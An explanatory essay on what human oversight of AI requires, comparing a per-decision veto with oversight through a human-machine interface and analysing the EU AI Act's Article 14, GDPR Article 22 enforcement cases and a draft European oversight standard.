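# Does human oversight of AI require a human able to overrule every decision, or only a suitable human-machine interface?

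## What is the difference between overruling every decision and overseeing through an interface?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system in use and can correct or stop it to reduce harm. Lawmakers and regulators ask for it where software makes decisions that can injure people or deprive them of a job, a benefit or a loan. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Engineers worked out its main concepts in the 1970s for remotely operated machines, and the phrase "human in the loop" comes from their work.

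"Human oversight" has two readings. The every-decision reading requires a person who can overrule each decision before it takes effect. The interface reading requires only a human-machine interface good enough for someone to understand, monitor, redirect and stop the system, even if that person cannot overrule every decision. The interface consists of the displays, alarms and controls through which a person learns what the system is doing and acts on it.

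Automatic emergency braking in a car detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver has not. A bank's loan program reads an application and grants or refuses the credit. The sellers of either system can truthfully say that a human can overrule it.

UN Regulation 131, available on EUR-Lex, governs automatic emergency braking in buses and heavier trucks. It lets the driver take over at any point in the warning or the braking "through a conscious action", such as steering or flooring the accelerator. But emergency braking is over so quickly that the driver has little chance to judge whether the vehicle was right. Some drivers can also switch the whole function off. A UN working party discussing the rules for passenger cars and vans agreed to allow this, with misaligned sensors in mind, on the basis that switching off took more than one action, according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs,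 a site that tracks vehicle rules. Australia's expert told the meeting that 93 per cent of respondents to a survey said they never switched theirs off.

The loan program leaves plenty of time for a person to step in, but the bank's claim is vague. It could mean that an officer signs every loan, or that refusals go out each evening unless someone pulls one from the queue. It might only mean that a rejected applicant can complain, or that the head of credit could shut the program down.

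### Both readings at their strongest

The argument for requiring a human able to overrule every decision is that each error harms a particular person. If a program decides 99 applications in 100 correctly and wrongly refuses the other, a good average on a monitoring screen doesn't help the refused applicant. Only a person with the power to overrule that refusal could have prevented the harm. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the time before an output takes effect as the "critical window" for intervention. It adds that reviewers who check only a sample of decisions see them after they have taken effect, and may miss errors in cases outside the sample. However, the EDPS accepts sampling where the volume of decisions makes checking each one impractical.

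Defenders of the interface reading reply that a power to overrule is of little use to someone who cannot tell which decisions are wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes at length. An organisation installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because nobody can verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, so the operator can only judge from a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Defenders of the interface reading would therefore have people concentrate on things they can do, such as noticing that the system has left the conditions it was built for and stopping it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn this into a framework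 with two layers. People work with the AI system in the task layer, which is surrounded by an oversight layer, and information passes between the two for monitoring and intervention.

### Five powers behind one word

"Overrule" covers several powers that differ in when a person can use them and in what happens if the person does nothing. The table distinguishes five of them, with invented everyday examples.

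| Power | What the person can do | Emergency braking | Loan program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agree to a decision, which otherwise has no effect | The car brakes only once the driver confirms | An officer signs each loan before the bank pays out |
| Veto | Block or change a decision in time; otherwise it takes effect | The driver steers or floors the accelerator during braking | Refusals go out in the evening unless an officer pulls them |
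| Reversal | Undo a decision after it has taken effect | None | The bank reopens a refusal on appeal |
| Stopping the system | Halt it altogether | The driver switches the function off | The head of credit suspends the program |
| Limits set in advance | Fix bounds before the system runs, and revise them later | Someone adjusts how early the brakes engage | The bank caps the sum that the program may lend |

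Approval and veto can look the same on a screen, but they have different effects when the person does nothing. If the loan officer goes home ill, a system that requires approval issues no loans until someone takes over, while one that only allows a veto carries out every decision, including the mistakes. Which default is safer depends on the system. Loan applicants can wait a day for a signature, but a car that waited for consent to brake would hit the obstacle ahead.

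In aviation, the two approaches are called management by consent, where the automation needs approval to act, and management by exception, where it can start actions on its own. In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them. These stated preferences suggest that even people who care a good deal about control will give up approval when they are busy, but they don't show which arrangement is safer.

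Reversing a decision helps only to the extent that its effects can be undone. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, though by then someone else may have bought the house the applicant wanted, and nobody can undo a collision.

Overruling a system changes a single decision, while stopping it halts them all. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the two powers separately. An operator's task description should state that they may override decisions, and a formal mechanism should also give them "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. An officer who blocks one wrongful refusal helps that applicant but leaves the fault in place for the next. The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until someone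 has dealt with the risk. This rules out relying on case-by-case overruling to correct a program that is wrong too often. Oversight could still require a human able to overrule every decision, since a person can hold that power and seldom use it.

Limits set in advance apply to every decision, including those made too fast for anyone to watch. But they catch only the kinds of problems people anticipated, at least until someone revises the limits.

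### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI usually sort these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", which was once a literal one. In what the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control, a computer runs this loop by itself. It reads its sensors, moves a machine and reads the sensors again, and nobody approves each movement. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes Sheridan's definition, in which the human operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from" the computer.

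"Human in the loop" first described oversight through an interface. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, identify a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop: a circuit of sensors and actuators, extended so that a person can monitor or reprogram it. Rahwan still used the phrase in roughly that sense in 2017, for an operator who handles supervision and exceptions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several fields whose meanings have since merged. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In machine learning, the human gives the feedback that trains the model. Only the meaning from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions, implies approval.

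Recent usage is narrower. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with AI in critical infrastructure, defines each position by a role. A human in the loop is a gatekeeper who must approve high-impact or safety-critical actions before the system can take them. A human on the loop is a supervisor who can interrupt or take back control of a system that otherwise runs alone. A human in command is a policy-maker who sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for something close to "in command" and gives a drawback for each position. Approving each decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Someone who reviews only aggregate performance can cover far more decisions but sees harm to individuals late.

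In European policy, the terms go back to guidelines published on 8 April 2019 by a group of experts appointed by the European Commission (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The experts defined human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and said that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats the point in its guide to the AI Act's oversight rules. Human-in-command means overseeing the system's overall activity, deciding when to use it and whether to use it at all in a given situation, and making sure that someone can ignore a decision it has made. The experts added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the system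 needs.

The guidelines were not law, and "often" allows for cases where checking every decision is both possible and wise. Still, they make it hard to argue that EU policy initially equated oversight with checking every decision.

Wilson and colleagues think the loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems. A friend who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on information and normally expects no action, while a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A loan program has no such return path, because its data come from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to each of them. So a bank that advertises a human in the loop may let its customers imagine that this person is in control when they are only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call such language "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

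### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them by the human's causal role instead of their position. A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the human could intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself.

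Approval is a gate, while veto, stopping and revisable limits are switches. Reversal is harder to classify. Baum and Laux have a category for delayed review, but there the reviewer corrects the system's future behaviour, whereas an applicant wrongly refused last month needs someone to undo that refusal.

The definitions settle some cases that the metaphor leaves open. A mandatory signature is a gate, even if the person signs routinely. A supervisor who watches a decision and lets it pass makes no causal difference to it, but is not idle, because they would have intervened if the decision had been defective.

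The same test reveals a gap in the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not. Baum and Laux look at the version that Sheridan published with Parasuraman and Wickens in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale presents this as one more increase in machine authority. Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the human has, from a gate at level 5 to a switch at level 6, which the scale does not mark.

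The break matters more in practice when the veto window is short. An officer with a whole day and a short queue can examine each refusal as closely as if it needed a signature, but an officer with ten seconds and a long queue has no time to examine them, so the veto is a formality.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, criticizes the ten levels for a different reason. They run from human control to computer automation, so more of one seems to mean less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as separate dimensions and wants designs that score high on both. The interface reading rests on roughly the same hope, that a person can control a highly automated system.

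One machine can combine several of these arrangements, as Baum and Laux show with an autonomous car. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lane, so the human is a gate for lane changes. It chooses routes around traffic by itself, but the human may override the route, which makes the human a switch. It also brakes in emergencies, too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. If the human can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance of the braking, perhaps within a legal range, they still have what Baum and Laux call an anticipatory role, because they shape what the car may do before it does it. Such limits must stay open to revision in light of how the system behaves, or they are just part of the design. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore has to be decided separately for each of the car's functions.

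Baum and Laux's conclusion counts against the view that oversight requires a human able to overrule every decision. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and to intervene where necessary so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. A person who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, and if they click without judging, they oversee nothing. One person can both take part in the process and oversee it, and sometimes nobody else is available, but the two roles are in tension because taking part in a process makes a person familiar with it and may take away the distance that oversight needs.

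Part of this is true by definition. Someone who believes oversight requires a human able to overrule every decision could accept all of it and still demand a way to overrule each decision before it takes effect. But a human approving every decision is no longer enough to show that a system has human oversight.

### Any decision and each decision

Even after sorting the powers, "a human can overrule every decision" is still ambiguous. It can mean that the person could overrule any one decision they pick, or that they are in a position to judge each decision and overrule those that are wrong.

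Suppose the loan program decides 500 applications a day and an officer needs ten minutes to judge one. In eight hours the officer can judge 48, so 452 decisions go out unexamined even though the officer could overrule any of them. Similarly, under the rule for braking in trucks and buses, the driver can override every braking event but may have no way of knowing when the vehicle is wrong.

Most of the effort in overruling decisions goes into judging them. Mitchell and colleagues write that a person approving the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and previous actions. They find that governance frameworks give some guidance on what overseers must be able to do, but little on whether anyone can realistically do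 it at each decision point.

Human overseers can lack other things they need besides time. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Client advisers had formal authority to override any category. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. If formal authority were enough, the Polish system would count as a model of human oversight, so a serious defender of the every-decision reading has to require that someone can also judge each case.

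### Where the readings meet

The Polish advisers lacked a decent interface, among other things. A veto is useless unless the person knows that a decision is pending, sees enough to judge it, and has a control that works in the time left. Anyone who wants power over every decision therefore needs a good interface too, probably a better one than a supervisor who watches for exceptions needs.

Oversight through an interface also requires some means of intervening, because an interface without one only displays information. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in place of teachers' predictions, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Neither reading would count the group's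 role as oversight, however much its members saw.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, and is clearest in emergency braking, where no one can judge each decision in time. On the demanding version of the every-decision reading, this function has no human oversight, so a regulator must either forbid it or make an exception. On the interface reading, people can oversee it well if they set and revise its limits, can see when it misbehaves and can switch it off. Loans are a harder case for the interface reading because a bank could hold each refusal until a person has judged it. A bank that uses only a dashboard and a stop button therefore cannot justify that choice by a lack of time.

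## What does the law require?

The loan program and the emergency brake fall under different EU rules. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a loan program (the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market) will have to build it so that people can oversee it and override its outputs, but Article 14 won't require anyone to approve each loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, goes further by generally forbidding organisations to leave decisions with serious effects on a person entirely to software. A truck's emergency brake falls under vehicle law, and Article 14 applies to it only indirectly.

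Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. EU lawmakers postponed it in July 2026, and the first providers now have until December 2027 to comply.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The wording discussed here is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as given on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's help desk for the Act.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". A high-risk system therefore needs an interface whether or not a human must also be able to overrule every decision. The paragraph refers to overseeing the system and does not mention individual outputs.

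Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as data quality and accuracy. Oversight therefore adds protection to a system that should already work well. The word "minimise" implies that oversight will not catch every error.

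Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Kind of ability |
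|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and spot anomalies | Knowing |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong | Knowing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Acting on one case |
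| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or stop the system in a safe state | Acting on the whole system |

A system is in a safe state when the risk it poses is acceptably low, as when a train has stopped. The Spanish supervisory agency AESIA writes in its guide that points (d) and (e) "absolutely determine the level of human oversight". This is fair with respect to the overseer's power, but an overseer who lacks the knowledge covered in the first three points will not know when to use that power.

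Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. At least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

### The textual case for power over every decision

Point (d) gives the strongest support to the view that a human must be able to overrule every decision. Overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", which includes a single case. A stop button doesn't reverse a loan refusal that the program has just issued. Lawmakers also put the stop in a separate point, and point (d) would be superfluous if a stop were always enough. A bank that gave its overseers only a dashboard and a stop button would therefore struggle to show that it had the oversight Article 14 describes.

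Other parts of the article support the same reading. Fundamental rights belong to individuals, so a provider can hardly claim to protect them by keeping the average error low. Point (c) concerns interpreting outputs, which implies that somebody looks at them.

The EU's institutions have used even broader language outside the Act. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes a joint declaration of February 2023 in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission committed themselves to human oversight of all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. But the declaration is a political commitment without legal force, and another clause limits the commitment to proportionate measures. It also concerns monitoring outcomes, which is less than a power to overrule them.

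Point (d) does not fully support the every-decision reading. That reading requires a power that people can use before a decision takes effect, but to "reverse" an output is to undo it afterwards. Because point (d) lists its verbs as alternatives, with "or", a provider could argue that a loan program complies if an officer can reopen any refusal the next morning. That argument is reasonable for loans but fails for a machine that can injure someone.

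Point (d) also gives overseers a power they can use in any case they choose, but it neither requires them to examine every case nor sets a minimum time for examining one.

### The textual case for an interface

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list in paragraph 4, including point (d). A provider may therefore argue that a power to override individual outputs is inappropriate for a system that acts within a fraction of a second, and that overseers should rely on monitoring, limits and the ability to stop the system. Paragraph 3 supports this argument by tying oversight to the system's autonomy and context. These qualifications suggest that lawmakers did not want to require a veto over every output of every high-risk system.

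The history of the article also supports a flexible reading. Griesel and Matschak recount that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed several possible forms of oversight. A person could validate an output before it took effect, or review and revise it afterwards. People could monitor the system in operation and correct it in real time or switch it off. Designers could also build in limits at which the system would hand the decision to a human. The Commission thus treated prior approval as one of several forms of oversight, and wanted the choice to depend on the intended use and the effects on people.

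The wording of point (d) seems to have a related origin. In 2019 the Commission's expert group distinguished human-in-the-loop, the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, from the broader human-in-command. AESIA's guide explains point (d) in almost exactly the terms it uses elsewhere for human command. The agency doesn't remark on this overlap, but the overlap suggests that lawmakers took point (d) from the broader concept rather than from human-in-the-loop.

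Proportionality has limits, though. Griesel and Matschak observe that every system under these rules is already high-risk, so providers have less room to choose light measures. Because oversight must be "commensurate" with risk, greater risk calls for more of it. A provider who invokes proportionality also needs a reason why an override would be inappropriate in that case. The need for speed is a good reason for an emergency brake, but a poor one for a loan refusal that could wait.

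The Act's recitals explain its purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says systems should have mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". The word "if" leaves room for an overseer who watches and usually does not intervene. The recital also calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. These constraints are limits set in advance, though Article 14 does not mention them by name.

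### What the two-person rule implies

For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 requires human approval in the strict sense. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Lawmakers wrote an approval requirement for only one kind of system, so they evidently knew how to write one. They introduced it with the words "in addition", which would make little sense if paragraphs 1 to 4 already required someone to confirm every output.

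The contrast between paragraph 5 and the rest of the article is strong evidence against a general duty to approve each output. Paragraph 5 could be read as only raising the number of people who must confirm an output from one to two, and the recital's description of it as an "enhanced" requirement would fit that reading. But the article would then have to contain a duty for one person to confirm each output, and it doesn't. The closest provision is point (d), which gives overseers a power to depart from an output but does not cover outputs they leave alone.

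It is much weaker evidence about a veto, because lawmakers could consistently have required approval for face matches and a chance to block the outputs of all other systems. "Override" in point (d) quite naturally covers the power to block an output. Article 14 doesn't mention a pause that would let someone use this power before the output takes effect, so whether a provider must build one in depends on what is appropriate and proportionate for the particular system. For the loan program, a pause of a few hours would cause little disruption and spare applicants a wrongful refusal, so leaving it out would be difficult to justify. A pause would not work for a system that must act at once to prevent an injury.

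Even the approval rule for biometrics has exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Griesel and Matschak report that in 2021 the Commission said AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in these areas. According to the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically. Such a log can prove that two people clicked, but not that each of them looked at the faces.

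A person still has to be involved in some of these police cases. Article 26 forbids law enforcement authorities from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a "post-remote" system, which searches recorded footage after the event. So an officer might not need a second officer to confirm a match, but does need grounds beyond the match itself for such a decision.

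### What Article 14 leaves to the deployer

Article 14 is mostly about what a system allows people to do. A loan program can have an excellent override function even if nobody at the bank has time to use it. Article 26 sets out the corresponding duties of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the May 2026 version, which predates the July amendments.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This last duty concerns the system as a whole, and overruling individual cases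 does not fulfil it.

Advisers at the Polish employment offices had formal authority but too little time and training. The offices would have had trouble defending their job-seeker algorithm under these rules, because formal authority is only one of the things Article 26 requires.

But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and activities when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 fixes how many cases one overseer may handle or how long they should spend on each, so a deployer that assigns one trained officer to 500 applications a day breaks no numerical rule. The best argument against this arrangement rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), together with the duty of support. No court has yet decided how much "effectively" demands, because the duties do not yet apply.

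### Data protection law and the human who looks first

The GDPR is the stricter law for decisions about individuals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone credit can be such a decision.

The right has exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. So Article 22 requires by default that a human take part before the decision takes effect, but where an exception applies, it is enough that a human can reverse the decision afterwards.

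A human veto may not be enough to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. If a bank sends out loan refusals every evening unless an officer stops one, the officer has contributed nothing to the refusals they never opened, so on the most natural reading these remain solely automated. The arrangement might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, unless the bank can rely on an exception.

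A human at the end of the process may not be enough either. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who simply follows the score therefore does not take the process outside Article 22. The court did not specify how much weight the employee would have to give other evidence before the score stopped being decisive.

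The largest case so far under Article 22 involved no such employee. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them when low ratings persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. According to the summary, Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed against the fine.

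*Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that had passed on the drivers' complaints, says the deactivations were treated as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". That makes the case clear on its facts, but it limits what other companies can learn from it, because the authority didn't have to say how much human involvement would have been enough.

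The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions to block drivers "should have been looked at first by a human being", according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. On that view, a driver's chance to complain afterwards does not make up for the lack of human review beforehand. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a post on a training company's blog, reports Uber's reply that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The involvement of people matters more than the chance to challenge, because Verdier's objection was that no human looked at the decisions first.

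In March 2025, the Dutch authority put out for consultation a draft on what the human has to do. As PPC Land describes it, reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants. Hennis proposes a harsher test, that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that their power is real. That would catch rubber-stamping, but it would also penalise a company whose system is seldom wrong, since a reviewer who examines 200 sound recommendations and accepts them all has done the job. It would be fairer to test how reviewers handle recommendations known to be wrong.

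Other authorities have applied Article 22 well beyond ride-hailing. PPC Land mentions an Austrian ruling of September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators, and a Berlin court that in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company for running automated credit checks before visiting customers. These cases show that the article applies to many businesses, but they are less helpful in settling what a reviewer must do.

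In a pending Dutch case, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. No court has ruled on this. If the foundation wins, it would hardly be practical for Uber to have a person approve each fare while a passenger waits. Uber would need to bring the decisions under one of the exceptions and offer drivers human review on request, or change how the system works.

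Public bodies can rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law only if the law provides suitable safeguards. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority found that the Dutch law implementing the GDPR does not itself contain these safeguards, because it leaves them to each public body, so automated decisions are lawful only if other legislation supplies them (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Dutch general administrative law often can, if officials apply it well, but they must check this in advance for each process. For vulnerable groups and particularly sensitive decisions, the authority wants extra safeguards, such as good access to the body that took the decision.

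A safeguard that people have to invoke works only if they know about it. PPC Land reports that, in survey research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. This is a serious weakness of oversight by reversal, because errors come to light only when the people affected know their rights and have the energy to use them.

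Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would clarify that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have taken the decision. According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under that text. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, though both are called "Digital Omnibus".

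### The draft European standard

Providers will look to European standards for what Article 14 means in engineering terms. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. Drafts can change after an enquiry. A standard gives providers a legal presumption that they comply with the Act only once the standards bodies have adopted it and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

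The draft's table of contents lists a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters therefore expect that some high-risk systems will act too fast for a person to step in, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Article 14 requires a real-time veto over every output. The title doesn't show whether the provider's remedy is tighter limits, more testing or keeping such a system off the market. Another clause covers overload and conflict, so the drafters did not assume that overseers have unlimited attention.

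The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these headings is about approving outputs in advance. The draft does include a clause on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" under remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match. The drafters thus seem to draw the same contrast between biometrics and everything else.

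The draft covers more than a stop button, however. It has separate clauses for functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and another for the transition to a safe state. This follows points (d) and (e) closely and suggests that a provider should consider each power separately. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness mentioned in point (b).

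### Official guidance

AESIA's guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, is not binding, and the agency plans to update it for the amended Act. It suggests that providers include a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice. This would give better evidence of oversight than a signature on every decision. The guide also states that a human must be present at some point in the process, but does not specify which point.

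In one worked example in AESIA's guide, an insulin pump misreads a patient's blood because of a physical fault and proposes the wrong dose, which the patient takes without a doctor supervising the prescription. AESIA concludes that control has passed entirely to a fallible system, which seems to imply that a doctor should check each dose. But the guide's interface for doctors is meant to give them information to make sure that the doses are having the right effect, which they can do only after the patient has received them. Supervising the treatment as a whole is more realistic, because someone who needs insulin at three in the morning cannot wait for a doctor's signature. That supervision alone would not have caught the first wrong dose, so the pump also needs a dose limit or a check on its sensor.

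The European Commission has so far offered less help. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk, and their general part does not discuss how closely a human must be involved. The Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements high-risk systems must meet. It also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

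Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if the rest of its marketing promotes them. Having a human sign off on the output does not automatically take a system out of the category either. Article 14(4)(b) expressly covers systems that only inform or recommend, so lawmakers expected that a person would formally make the decision with some high-risk systems.

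### When Article 14 applies, and to which products

Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and border control, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, it applies from 2 August 2028. The deployers' duties in Article 26 follow the same timetable. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers moved them partly because the technical standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

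According to the Commission's draft guidelines, systems already on the market before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The same regulation narrowed the range of products that count as high-risk. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the preamble, this now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that solely assists the user, optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify on that ground. The provider's own description therefore carries considerable weight. A driver-assistance feature sold as a convenience can still hurt someone when it fails, and other rules have to address that risk.

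Article 14 does not apply directly to many of the machines most likely to kill people. Under the amended scope rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 is not among them. Those laws cover motor vehicles, agricultural vehicles, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways and civil aviation, so the truck's emergency brake and an automated train are both outside Article 14. Article 14 does apply to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas and electricity, because Annex III covers those uses.

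The Act of 2024 placed machinery in Section A, along with medical devices, lifts and toys, and Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in Section A products. But the regulation of July 2026 amends the EU's machinery law as well as the AI Act, so the 2024 position may no longer hold for industrial robots. Even for products that stay in Section A, the Commission can now limit particular requirements of the Act where the product's own safety law protects people equally well.

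Article 14 still has some influence on vehicles, trains and aircraft. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under the laws in Section B, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. It must therefore consider what a driver, a train controller or a remote pilot should be able to see and do, but it doesn't have to give any of them a veto.

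## Why would anyone insist that a human can overrule every decision?

Article 14 does not require a human veto over every output, and vehicle law lets a truck brake before its driver could judge whether it should, but lawmakers could be wrong. The case for a stricter rule comes largely from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A wrong decision by such a weapon can kill someone, and nobody can reverse it. Most of the arguments also apply to decisions about loans, job suspensions and medical treatment, though often less strongly.

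### Who answers for a decision nobody could stop?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally blame a person for what a machine does only if they had some control over it, meaning that they knew roughly how it would behave and could have changed that. Somebody usually has this control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer is responsible if a lift falls because of a bad weld, and the operator is responsible if it falls because they overloaded it. But neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict everything it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

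Matthias described a problem without arguing for a veto, but a veto looks like an obvious solution. If a loan officer could have blocked a wrongful refusal but let it through, the applicant has someone to ask for an explanation.

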